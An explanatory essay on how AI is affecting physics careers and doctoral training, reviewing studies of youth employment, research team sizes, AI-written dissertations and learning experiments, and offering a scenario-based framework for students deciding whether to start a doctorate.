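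In spring 2026, more than 60% of physics departments reported fewer international applications. About half saw little change in American applications, and the rest were split evenly between increases and decreases. If AI were putting people off physics, American applications should have fallen too, so AI had no visible effect on demand at that point. But most of those students would have applied around the end of 2025, before AI agents solved famous problems in mathematics. People applying now, for autumn 2027, are the first to have seen those results.

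### Entry-level jobs outside science

The best-known evidence that AI affects careers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used monthly records from ADP, which handles payroll for other companies, to follow the same set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. The researchers sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

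Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

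Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid. Total employment in the sample still grew by about 6%.

The main alternative explanation is a slump in technology hiring that began before ChatGPT. Technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which would have hurt young programmers even without AI. But the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and it was still widening long after interest rates had peaked.

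Other objections are harder to answer. The gap shrinks when the three economists account for how educated the workers in each occupation are. This could mean that something else is hurting graduates, or that AI is especially good at what people learn at university. Employment in exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists say they can't yet determine how much of the gap AI caused.

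Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, compares industries in each state by their exposure to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, again mainly because employers hired less. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to changes in interest-rate policy.

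The fall in hiring started almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, which makes me slightly doubt that AI caused it. The first ChatGPT could do only a small part of a programmer's job, and few companies could have reorganised around it within months. Employers might have hired less because they expected better models, but the timing also fits a hiring slump that began at about the same time.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to have caused the weak job market, because unemployment has risen for young people with and without degrees, and those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This is a good argument against blaming AI for all youth unemployment, but it doesn't explain why young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind other young workers.

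### From a degree to a first job

Studies of occupations miss graduates who train for one job and end up in another. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) avoided this problem by linking bachelor's graduates' majors to their later employment and earnings, wherever they worked. They rated each major's exposure to AI by how many tasks AI could do in the jobs its graduates typically took before ChatGPT. A major outside computing can therefore count as exposed because its graduates often become programmers.

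They then compared successive classes from more and less exposed majors. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors became five percentage points less likely to have a job in the quarter after graduation, and their initial earnings fell by 13%. Gioino (2026), *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors are working retail*, reports in Fortune that about half of the lost earnings came from lower pay within the same industries, and half from graduates moving into other industries, often restaurants and shops. The differences narrowed but hadn't disappeared by the end of the study.

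Hill (2026) points out in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that earnings in the most exposed group had started to weaken before ChatGPT. Hill, who writes about higher education, had long thought it was too early to blame AI. The new study made him think AI was increasingly likely to be adding to graduates' problems, though nobody can say how much.

Students have reacted later than employers. Gioino reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science was 3.6% lower in autumn 2025 than a year before, and 8.4% lower in spring 2026. Goldman Sachs, which Gioino also cites, put the fall at more than 10% for the 2025–26 academic year. In a survey by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, about 42% of bachelor's students had reconsidered their major because of AI.

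Fortune (2026) quotes a Goldman Sachs economist who thinks students are responding faster than in earlier downturns because AI is in the news so much. But students don't seem to be avoiding every degree exposed to AI. The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, contrasts the fall in computer science with engineering, which also counts as exposed.

Enrolment figures reflect students' expectations about jobs, which can be wrong. If many students avoid computing, those who still study it may face less competition in 2030, and so may physicists who apply for the same data-science jobs.

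### Do these findings apply to research posts?

They probably apply best to physicists who leave research. About a third of new physics PhDs who stay in the United States go into the private sector, where many work in software or data science. A company that hires fewer junior programmers might also hire fewer physicists to write programs.

The match with postdocs is much weaker. Most people who finish a physics doctorate are in their late twenties, and in ADP's records the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations was much smaller among workers over 25. An effect on postdocs could also take several years to appear. A firm that needs less help can stop recruiting within weeks, but a professor with a three-year grant for a postdoc has little reason to leave the post empty.

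One of the Stanford results does fit the argument that AI threatens beginners in research more than their supervisors. Young workers lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. A student repeating a published distance estimate for galaxies mostly needs codified knowledge, while a professor who suspects that the sample is too bright needs tacit knowledge. This is only an analogy, though, because the Stanford team didn't study research groups.

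Counts of advertised posts would be more direct evidence. No count of postdoc and faculty jobs in physics seems to have been published for 2025 and 2026, so the nearest figures come from other subjects. The economist John List wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Economics job market update* (2025) that in late 2025, advertisements for economists were down 20% from a year earlier, and full-time academic posts in the United States were down 33%. The market for political scientists was also still shrinking in the first half of 2026, mainly because universities advertised fewer non-tenure-track posts, according to the American Political Science Association's *2026 6-Month APSA eJobs Report* (2026).

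Academic posts for economists outside the United States fell by only 13%. Economists everywhere can use the same AI models, so the much larger fall in the United States seems to be due to American policy. US federal government hiring fell by 71%, which List attributed to government cuts and a shutdown. AI agents can do much of an economist's data analysis, so they could have contributed to the fall elsewhere, but so could many other things.

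### Smaller teams with fewer juniors

The most direct evidence on research teams comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), a study of 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. It identified about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total. They then compared the number of authors on papers that used AI with the number on papers that didn't.

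| People per paper | Without AI | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors, who had never led a project | 2.89 | 1.99 | −31% |
| Established scientists | 4.01 | 3.58 | −11% |
| Total | 6.90 | 5.57 | −19% |

About two-thirds of the difference in team size comes from juniors. AI replacing beginners' work could explain this, but a simpler explanation is that a paper using AI to analyse existing data may have fewer juniors because it needs no one to grow cells or recruit patients. To rule this out, somebody would have to follow the same groups before and after they started using AI.

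"AI" here also mostly means machine learning from before ChatGPT, such as programs that classify images. Someone often has to prepare the data and train the model, which is typical work for a student. AI agents can do that work themselves, so their effect on teams could be larger. Hao and colleagues looked at recent papers that used language models, and their preliminary results were consistent with the older ones.

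For individual scientists, however, using AI was associated with publishing about three times as many papers a year and receiving nearly five times as many citations. Among junior scientists who went on to lead projects, those who used AI took an average of 7.3 years to do so, and those who didn't use it took 8.7. The team counted the last author listed on each paper as the project leader, which doesn't work in particle physics, where author lists are often alphabetical.

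These differences could easily overstate the benefit of AI. A scientist counts as a user after publishing a single AI paper, and people who publish a lot have more chances to do so. Suppose 0.75% of papers use AI at random. Someone with two papers then has a 1.5% chance of counting as a user, while someone with 50 papers has a 31% chance. AI users would look much more productive even if AI did nothing for them. Hao and colleagues reduced this concern by comparing scientists with similar early careers and found that the advantage in papers and citations remained, but they say they can't fully establish the cause.

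The career results also leave out everyone who was still publishing after 2022, because the team couldn't yet tell how those careers would end. The results therefore can't show how ChatGPT or later agents have affected anyone's chance of leading a group.

Even if AI helps the people who use it, total employment could still fall. A student who learns machine learning might get a permanent post sooner, while the group that trained the student hires two juniors for its next project instead of three. Hao and colleagues counted people per paper, so their data can't show whether the number of papers grew enough to make up for smaller teams.

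### Researchers who leave for AI companies

AI has changed careers most clearly in AI research. In a study of 42,000 AI researchers in the United States, 68% worked in industry by 2019, up from 48% in 2001, according to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The move from universities to companies sped up after 2017, when researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models.

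Higher pay is an obvious reason to move to industry. Between 2001 and the end of the study, earnings either at the threshold of the top 1% or within it rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. Researchers who moved to industry permanently earned 63% more than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. They also published 65% fewer papers a year and took out far more patents, so other scientists could read less of their work.

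Computing power matters too. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. He expects most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. 张 reported his comments in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

More recently, AI companies have recruited from other subjects. The same article lists Maissam Barkeshli, a theoretical physicist, among the professors who joined AI companies in 2026. In July, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman said he would join OpenAI's safety division, minutes after winning the most prestigious prize in mathematics (Tiku 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). Google and Anthropic had also hired three leading economics professors since May.

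These numbers are still small outside computing. In a rough count, The Atlantic found more than 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr. US physics departments alone recorded 425 faculty departures in 2022–23. When a professor leaves, the university can advertise the post again, which gives a postdoc a chance.

AI has also affected physicists earlier in their careers. In the AIP survey described earlier, nearly one in five employed new physics PhDs had jobs that involved AI development. Some of them would have found other technical work without AI, so the figure doesn't measure how many jobs AI has added for physicists. But it does show that many physicists now work on developing AI, which might replace some of their colleagues.

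### What nobody has counted

No published study has followed physics groups to find out whether they take on fewer students and postdocs after they start using AI agents. Enrolment figures can't show this, because departments are already cutting places for lack of money. Surveys of career intentions can't show it either, because a student who plans to leave may be replaced by another who wants the job.

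A modest effect would be hard to see. Based on AIP's figures for the classes of 2021 and 2022, about 900 new physics PhDs a year took postdocs or other temporary jobs in the United States. If AI reduced that number by 5%, there would be about 45 fewer, spread over hundreds of research groups. Ordinary changes in grant funding could easily hide a drop that small. So could the smaller PhD classes that entered in 2025 and 2026, since most of those students will finish in the early 2030s.

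It is even harder to record why a position went unfilled. If a professor's grant shrinks and an AI agent can do the calculations, the professor might not replace a postdoc who leaves. The professor would have hired someone if there had been more money, and might have found the money elsewhere if there had been no agent. The department's records would show only that it had one fewer postdoc.

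## Does relying on AI weaken the training of new scientists?

AI probably weakens training when it does work that students need to practise, and can help when they use it for hints, explanations and extra exercises. Experiments on school pupils, undergraduates and software engineers fit this pattern, but nobody seems to have published a similar experiment on doctoral students. Nearly 30% of new science and engineering PhDs in the United States now have AI-written text in their dissertations. Those graduates are less likely to go into academic research, but poorer training is only one possible reason.

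### How routine work teaches judgement

The worry rests on the view that much of a scientist's ability is tacit, and that students have traditionally developed it through slow, hands-on work with many failures, as Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) argue in *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*

In the galaxy project, a student who spends three weeks cleaning the data looks at thousands of galaxies and may notice that nearly all of those with spectra are bright. An agent could clean the same data in minutes, and perhaps better. The student would then have little reason to look through the data, and might take much longer to learn to suspect a biased sample.

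A student who relies on AI publishes sooner, but years later is less prepared to judge a result that nobody can check against a known answer. Refusing to use AI is also hard. Gross and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI increases competition at journals and conferences, which gives students more reason to use it. Using AI could therefore be a sensible choice for each student and still leave the field with worse scientists.

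Professors' incentives may change too. *Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* (2026) criticises academics for relying on students and postdocs for routine tasks, and says their main job has become handing out work and keeping papers moving. It says astrophysicists have no incentive to spend time on novices. If professors took on students mainly to get routine work done, AI removes much of their reason to do so. But Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* argues that graduate students have never been only workers, because doctoral programmes also bring new people into a field and teach them how it judges evidence.

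The argument has two weak points. Scientists who did routine work may overestimate how much it taught them, and students who skip it may learn the same judgement in other ways, such as by checking an AI agent's work.

### The loss of starter projects

A starter project used to both teach a student the literature and techniques of a field and produce a small original result. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 physics problems would until recently have made good first projects. They now consider such problems inappropriate for beginners unless everybody understands that the aim is to work through the problem rather than get the answer.

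Professors used to spend hours explaining the subject to a slow beginner partly because they wanted the result of the student's project. The best agent now produces that result for a few dollars, so the professor's time goes only toward training the student. Students also used to finish a first project knowing something that nobody else knew, and they sometimes published it. Repeating a calculation that an agent can do is more like solving a textbook exercise, which may teach the student just as much but won't help them get a postdoc.

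The old starter project even has an advantage as an exercise, because the student can compare each step with the agent's. But having the agent also makes it very easy to skip the work.

Moving beginners straight to harder problems doesn't solve this. Even Schwartz's second-year problem took only two weeks with Claude. A theory student might now have to study for several years before reaching a calculation that an agent can't do, and by then the agents will have improved.

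Economics has a similar entry-level job, the research assistant, who cleans data and writes code in return for training, a reference and modest pay. Wallsten (2026), in *Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?*, used language models to read the acknowledgements of 11,718 National Bureau of Economic Research working papers issued between 2018 and October 2026. The share of papers that acknowledged an assistant fell from 40% before ChatGPT's release to 37% after it. Papers that acknowledged assistants named as many as before.

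The fall is small, and AI may not have caused it. Outside one series on statistical methods, the fall wasn't concentrated where authors said they had used AI. In that series, only 2 of 28 papers in 2026 thanked an assistant, while 8 disclosed AI use. But Wallsten picked out this case after looking at every programme. Acknowledgements also depend on how readily authors thank people. Papers come out long after the work behind them, so the effect of the newest agents may not be visible yet.

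### AI writing in 226,000 dissertations

Gross and colleagues studied about 226,000 people who earned doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. The group included nearly everyone in the life, physical and mathematical sciences, and about 85% of the engineers. The researchers ran every dissertation abstract and a sample of complete dissertations through Pangram, a commercial program that detects AI-generated text. The sample confirmed that AI writing in the abstract was a good guide to AI writing in the rest of the dissertation.

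They found no AI writing before 2023. 李惠钰, a reporter for China Science Daily, writes that the share of abstracts with AI writing rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026. The share was highest in mathematics and computer science, at 36%. According to Daniel Gross, Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated.

About half of the dissertations date from before 2023, and the lack of AI writing detected in these suggests that Pangram rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclose AI use. Gross and colleagues disclose that they used Claude Fable 5.1 to draft parts of their own paper, which they then revised substantially.

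The same team tested philosophy dissertations for Weinberg's *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* (2026). The share with AI writing rose from 1.3% in 2024 to 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% of those analysed so far in 2026. Weinberg cautions that these figures don't show how students used AI. Some may have written in another language and asked a model to translate, while others may have let it construct the argument. In the sciences, AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, which suggests that some of it came from students getting help with English.

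The method has a bigger gap for physics, because a student who has an agent do every calculation but writes the dissertation themselves counts as not using AI.

### Why AI users may be leaving academia

Gross and colleagues also used LinkedIn profiles to find where graduates worked, and compared people from the same programme and year. Those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to enter academic research and more likely to enter industry. Among graduates who had also done their undergraduate degree in the United States, AI users were 17% less likely to go into academia and 16% more likely to go into industry, according to 李. For example, if 30 of every 100 non-users became academics, about 25 of every 100 users would. The link was weaker for those who did their first degree abroad.

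Gross and colleagues use careers as a possible sign of how well students learned to do research, but it is a weak sign because good scientists also choose industry. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether writing with AI damaged anyone's skills or why those who used it were less likely to enter academia.

Causation could easily run the other way. Gross suggests that students who already plan to leave academia may use AI more because nobody in their next job will judge them by the dissertation. Even a small difference in AI use would be enough to produce the correlation. Suppose half of a class plans to stay in academia, and everyone follows their plan. If 26% of those staying and 34% of those leaving use AI, users will be 18% less likely than non-users to become academics, even though AI changed nobody's career. A student with an industry job and a fixed starting date also has a good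 reason to finish quickly.

Timing is another reason to doubt that lost training explains much of the difference. Most people who finished a US physics doctorate in 2025 had started by 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so they did their early hands-on work without it. AI could still have replaced some of what they would have learned from writing up. Students who start in 2026 could use capable agents throughout their doctorate, but they won't graduate until the early 2030s.

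### What students learn by writing

Writing up research may still be an important part of the training. Gross and colleagues argue that students often discover failures of logic and method when they have to state their ideas precisely. One student in *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of academic writing, gave a similar reason for not delegating the writing: "Writing itself is how I clarify my argument".

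Other students think AI helps them do this. In *Generative AI Use in Professional Graduate Thesis Writing* (2026), 82% of 79 students who had used AI for their theses said it helped clarify their argument and structure. About 22% felt they weren't thinking fully on their own. Students can overestimate or underestimate their own learning, and these students were in a professional graduate programme, not a research doctorate.

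In *Writing Is Not Thinking*, Fourie distinguishes using AI for language from using it for reasoning. He wants institutions to protect the practice that builds judgement, but to remove language barriers that keep good evidence out. A physicist who works out an argument in Portuguese and has a model translate it into English has done the thinking, unlike one who gives the model three plots and asks what they mean.

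### Experiments on learning with AI

The clearest evidence of harm comes from trials that gave people AI and then took it away. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes one in which nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, a tutoring version, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version gave hints that teachers had helped write, and was supposed to withhold the answer. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. In the exam that followed, which pupils took without AI, those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. The tutor group did about as well as the books-and-notes group.

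Shen and Tamkin found a similar drawback among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. A random half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, that half averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. People who asked the assistant to explain things did much better in the quiz than people who had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning.

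Trials in university courses have lasted longer, and their results conflict. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large US public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Across all courses, it lowered grades by 0.29 standard deviations, but the evidence for this was weaker. Students with the tutor also took part much less in the course's online activities, by 0.90 standard deviations.

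That suggests the students may have learned less because they stopped doing other coursework, not because the tutor gave them answers, which was the problem in the Turkish school. Some grades may also have fallen partly because instructors gave credit for taking part.

By contrast, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) found that AI helped students learn, in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, machine learning and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to start using them at once or wait a term. Most of the tools made students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they got an answer. Others simulated a client or a company that students had to question.

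The team measured learning with exams that students took without AI, usually on paper and under supervision. Scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when every student counted equally, or 0.26 when every class did. The first gain would move a median student to about the 63rd percentile, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The trial was too small to show which tools worked. Instructors who redesign a course may also teach it with more care, which could account for some of the gain.

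Getting a chatbot to hold back the answer isn't always easy. One of the instructors rewrote a chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept answering the questions that students were supposed to discuss. Another noticed that fewer students came to office hours. That saves time in a large course, but doctoral students could lose the kind of conversation that taught Demers so much.

The programming trial is probably the closest to doctoral training. Its participants were adults with some experience who had to learn a new tool to finish a piece of work, much as a new student learns a research group's software. But they spent only about an hour on it. The two university trials lasted long enough for habits to form, but the students were learning established material. None of the four trials tested whether people could choose a good problem or notice that a plausible result was wrong.

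Doctoral students may be better at using AI to learn than the students in these trials, because they are more experienced and often care more about the subject. But they also face a temptation that most of those students didn't, because letting AI do the analysis may get them a publication, whereas undergraduates who let it do their homework still have to take an exam without it.

### Less coding and more physics?

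Moreno and colleagues, whose AI agents analysed old collider data, think students would be better off without much of the routine work. A typical measurement in their field involves thousands of lines of code, most of it similar to existing code for dozens of other measurements, and poor documentation slows the work further. They accept that this work teaches programming, but argue that after a brief initial phase it adds little to a student's education and takes time away from physics.

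Much of this argument is convincing. A student who spends a month finding out why an undocumented program crashes learns mainly about that program. Fleming and colleagues say that much of a theorist's day-to-day work also needs very little new insight.

But Moreno and colleagues' experiment shows only that agents can write the code, not that students who stop writing it learn more physics. A group could use the time saved to produce a second paper instead. The team also warns that agents make subtle mistakes, such as selecting collisions in a way that biases the measurement, or leaving out an uncertainty that an experienced analyst would include. Today's experienced analysts learned to spot those mistakes by writing analyses themselves. The main question is therefore how long the "brief initial phase" has to be, and nobody has measured that.

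Computer algebra, software that manipulates formulas, is an encouraging precedent. Physicists have used it since the 1960s, and most theorists now use it for long integrals. Few would call that a threat to their students' education. Students still learn to integrate by hand first, so that they know what the software is doing and can recognise an absurd answer.

An agent takes over more of the thinking than computer algebra does, though. Someone using computer algebra still has to decide which integral to do. An agent can also choose the method, the approximations and the checks, which are the decisions a student is supposed to be learning to make. A student who has never made them is less likely to catch a mistake like the misused formulas in the black-hole problem.

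In *An open letter to academic colleagues consuming genAI*, Rincon (2026) rejects a colleague's comparison between refusing to use AI and refusing to use a computer. He writes that senior colleagues in physics, mathematics and astronomy told him AI had freed them from "tedious" work such as coding and writing papers. Unlike their students, they had done that work for years before handing it to AI.

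### Changes to the doctorate

The simplest proposal, from Chandra and colleagues, is to keep old starter projects as exercises. Departments would have to stop expecting publications from these projects, and funders would have to accept that a student's first year might produce no new results. Moreno and colleagues also want particle physicists to rethink how they train students and use their labour.

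*Astrophysics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence powered by Large Language Models* goes further and suggests that people might earn the doctorate while already working as astrophysicists, and that students would enter the field only with a reasonable assurance of a job in it. Students would feel less pressure to publish quickly because they would no longer be competing for a postdoc. But the field would train far fewer people, and employers would have to choose them before anyone knew whether they were good at research.

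Gross and colleagues looked for AI policies at 146 major US research universities and found few that explicitly covered dissertation research. Weinberg urges departments that want to limit AI writing in dissertations to do so now, before it becomes normal. He also worries that deans may ask why they should fund several years of unaided writing if AI could cut it to months.

Some supervisors have made their own rules. In July 2025, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, *I am no longer chairing defenses or joining committees where students use generative AI for their writing*, argued that supervisors who are relieved to stop editing students' drafts will spend the same time reading AI-generated text. An individual refusal is easy to enforce, but a student can usually find another committee member. A ban on all AI writing would also be hardest on students who use AI only to correct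 their English.

*What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a ten-week undergraduate probability course in which small-group tutorials replaced graded homework. Students still handed in written answers, but their mark for that part of the course depended only on their performance in the tutorials. A comparison group did ordinary graded homework and was advised not to use AI. Both groups had the same lectures and in-class exams, and the tutorial group learned more. Part of the gain may have come from extra time on the subject, because students in the comparison group could skip their weekly problem sessions.

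A research group could do something similar with a starter project. The student would use any tools they liked, then explain every step at a blackboard and say what would change if an assumption failed. Doctoral students already face an oral examination at the end of the degree, but that is too late to find out that they never understood their first calculation. Weekly sessions would take a professor an hour or two per student, and universities would have to value that time even when it didn't lead to a paper.

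## What can students and early-career researchers do?

A physics doctorate is still a reasonable choice for someone who has secure funding, wants to do the research for its own sake and would accept a job outside universities afterwards. Even before AI, it was a poor choice for someone who would be happy only as a professor, and AI adds to the risk.

Nearly all the available advice is opinion. Nobody has compared students who followed different advice, and AI agents change a great deal in much less time than it takes to finish a doctorate. Etingof (2026) warns that the advice in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, a guide for young mathematicians at MIT, will soon be out of date.

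### Is a doctorate still worth starting?

Most of the people who encourage students have established careers. In Computational Complexity's *The Future of Mathematics and Mathematicians* (2026), computer scientist Lance Fortnow told a worried young scientist to embrace research but be ready to change plans as AI improved. A commenter more bluntly told the student to have a plan B, citing US funding cuts.

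In *Letter to a PhD student*, Bessis advises someone close to graduating to finish the doctorate, but not to assume that a postdoc should follow. Bessis, a mathematician who gave up a permanent research post at 35, thinks technical training remains worthwhile even if machines take over the techniques, because it changes how people think. Art students still learn perspective, although cameras have recorded it for nearly two centuries. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the training has to take six years.

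Many physicists would add that a doctorate is worth doing for the understanding alone. *AI and the Research–Education Environment of Physics* (Thais, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2026) summarises a discussion among more than 20 physicists in Santa Barbara in December 2025. The participants argued that students enter graduate school to understand the world with their own minds, and that AI can't do this for them. That is a good reason for someone who would enjoy the years of study, but not for someone who mainly wants the job at the end.

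A permanent academic job was uncertain even without AI. *Early Career Issues in Particle Physics* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes a survey of more than 800 early-career researchers in Europe. Most wanted to stay in academia, but only 45% rated their chances of a permanent post as "okay or pretty good". New theory professors had taken an average of five to six years after the doctorate to get a faculty job. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2026 and follows that path would get one in about 2037.

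The years of study also cost money. A student who turned down a job paying, say, $65,000 a year for the median teaching assistant's stipend of about $28,000 would give up about $220,000 over six years, before tax. Some students will earn this back in well-paid jobs, but they can no longer assume that employers will value the same skills in 2032.

### One choice under three futures

Consider a student with a physics degree who can start a doctorate in theory, start one in experiment, or take a technical job now. Andrews (2026), in *Some Thoughts on AI and Research*, a note that an MIT economist wrote for his doctoral students, deals with the uncertainty by thinking through several possible outcomes separately. The same method works here, with three futures for the next ten years:

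- **Assistant.** AI is very useful, but physicists still do the hardest parts of each project.
- **Directed.** AI does most projects from start to finish, while a person chooses the question and judges the result.
- **Undirected.** AI chooses the questions too, and does better research without people than with them.

The table scores each choice from 0 to 10 by how satisfied the student would be after ten years, taking into account pay, security and interest in the work. The numbers are illustrative, and anyone using the method should replace them with their own.

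| Choice | Assistant | Directed | Undirected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory doctorate | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Experimental doctorate | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Job now | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The theory doctorate scores highest if AI stays an assistant, because this student likes theory best. If AI does most projects under direction, a few senior theorists might direct a lot of work and need little help, while experimental groups would still need people to build and repair equipment. If AI needs no direction, both doctorates lose much of their value, and a student who took the job at least has several more years of savings. The job scores only 4 in that case because AI might replace it too.

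If a score of 4 counts as tolerable, the job is tolerable in all three futures but never very good. Both doctorates are tolerable in the first two futures, though the theory doctorate is only barely so. The experimental doctorate scores at most two points below the best choice in any future, while the theory doctorate can score three points below it and the job four.

To choose, the student also needs to estimate how likely each future is. With probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, for example, the theory doctorate scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 6.7.

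| Weight on assistant, directed, undirected | Theory doctorate | Experimental doctorate | Job now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | **6.7** | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| 30%, 50%, 20% | 4.9 | **5.7** | 4.8 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 2.4 | 4.0 | **4.3** |

With these scores, theory scores higher than experiment only if the student thinks AI is more than 50% likely to remain an assistant. That much confidence is hard to justify, because agents already do many theorists' calculations. The job scores higher than the experimental doctorate only if the student thinks AI is more than 50% likely to need no direction.

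Personal taste can matter as much as the forecast. If the student dislikes laboratory work and takes two points off every experimental score, theory scores at least as high as experiment in all three futures, and with the middle set of weights it scores almost the same as the job.

A doctorate is also less risky if the student can leave early. Suppose that leaving after two years would raise the scores of both doctorates to 3.5 in the undirected future. Even with the most pessimistic weights, all three choices would then score between 4.1 and 4.4. But this works only if the student notices that the undirected future is arriving and leaves.

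In the most extreme outcome, AI becomes better than people at all intellectual tasks. Andrews argues that no skill a student learns now would then be worth much, so researchers can ignore that possibility when they decide what to learn. It still matters to someone deciding whether to start a research career, because a salary earned before then would keep its value. Andrews mentions that some people recommend earning as much as possible now, but says he is even less qualified to advise on leaving research than on research itself.

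### Experiment or theory?

Schwartz advises students who want a scientific career to look at experimental fields, especially those with hands-on work. He argues that no amount of computing can reveal what is in a particular cell or whether a geological fault is moving, so somebody has to measure it. Much of the work is also awkward for robots, such as reaching into a vacuum chamber to tighten a flange by touch, or moving a laser beam by a fraction of a millimetre. Schwartz is a theorist, so he has no obvious personal stake in the advice, but he also has less experience of the jobs he recommends.

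The physicists in Santa Barbara gave a related reason. They thought progress in physics was limited mostly by the need to design, build and run large experiments, and much less by a shortage of ideas. If AI produces more theories worth testing, the people who can test them may become more valuable.

But many experimental students spend most of their time at a computer. AI agents have already carried out standard measurements on old collider data, so a student who only analyses data may be about as exposed to AI as a theorist. Experiments also depend on large budgets, so a particle physics student would be safer joining a project that already has funding. Bhattacharya names two: an upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, which should provide research for two decades, and the Electron-Ion Collider on Long Island. The collider that might follow them has no approved funding.

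The case for going into theory is that AI may make it more exciting. Schwartz expects physicists to work on harder problems and make real advances. Theorists can also start without waiting for a machine to be built. But he also imagines that in about ten years theoretical physics might resemble music theory or French literature, a subject for people who enjoy thinking in a certain way. Universities employ people in those subjects, but a student should expect few posts and little outside demand.

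If a student likes theory and hands-on experiment about equally, experiment seems the better choice. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes from what AI can do now and not from how researchers' careers have turned out. A student who strongly prefers theory shouldn't switch because of a forecast, since people rarely do well for six years at something they dislike.

### What to ask a department

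A student's choice of supervisor may matter more than their choice of field. A committee at MIT (2026) heard that some instructors were considering using AI agents instead of undergraduate research assistants. The committee argued that university research is also an apprenticeship, and that the inefficiency of teaching beginners is part of its purpose. Applicants can try to find out whether a prospective supervisor agrees.

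These questions are worth asking before accepting an offer:

- **Funding.** How many years does the offer guarantee in writing, and who pays if the supervisor's grant ends?
- **Access to models.** Which models can students use, who pays, and is there a monthly limit? Does the group have its own computers, or does everyone share?
- **Rules on AI.** What may students use it for in coursework, research and the thesis? Who decides, and what happens if detection software flags a student's writing? The MIT committee considers such software quite unreliable.
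- **Training.** Will the supervisor give beginners problems that an agent could solve, and make time to discuss them? Does the supervisor expect students to use agents heavily?
- **Results.** Where did each of the last ten graduates go, and how many students left without a degree? Has the group taken fewer students since it began using agents?

Applicants should also ask current students the same questions when the supervisor isn't there. A list of the ten most recent alumni is more useful than a list of famous ones. Bhattacharya wants departments to give students a realistic picture of the job market early in the doctorate, but that information would help students more before they accept a place.

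The question about models can involve a lot of money. An ordinary subscription costs $20 a month. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), optimisation researchers report paying $800 a month for four larger subscriptions, which kept many agents working continuously in five areas of theory. Over a year, that would take about a third of a $28,000 stipend. They estimate that the same usage would have cost over $15,000 in the first four weeks at the pay-per-use rates some institutions have to pay.

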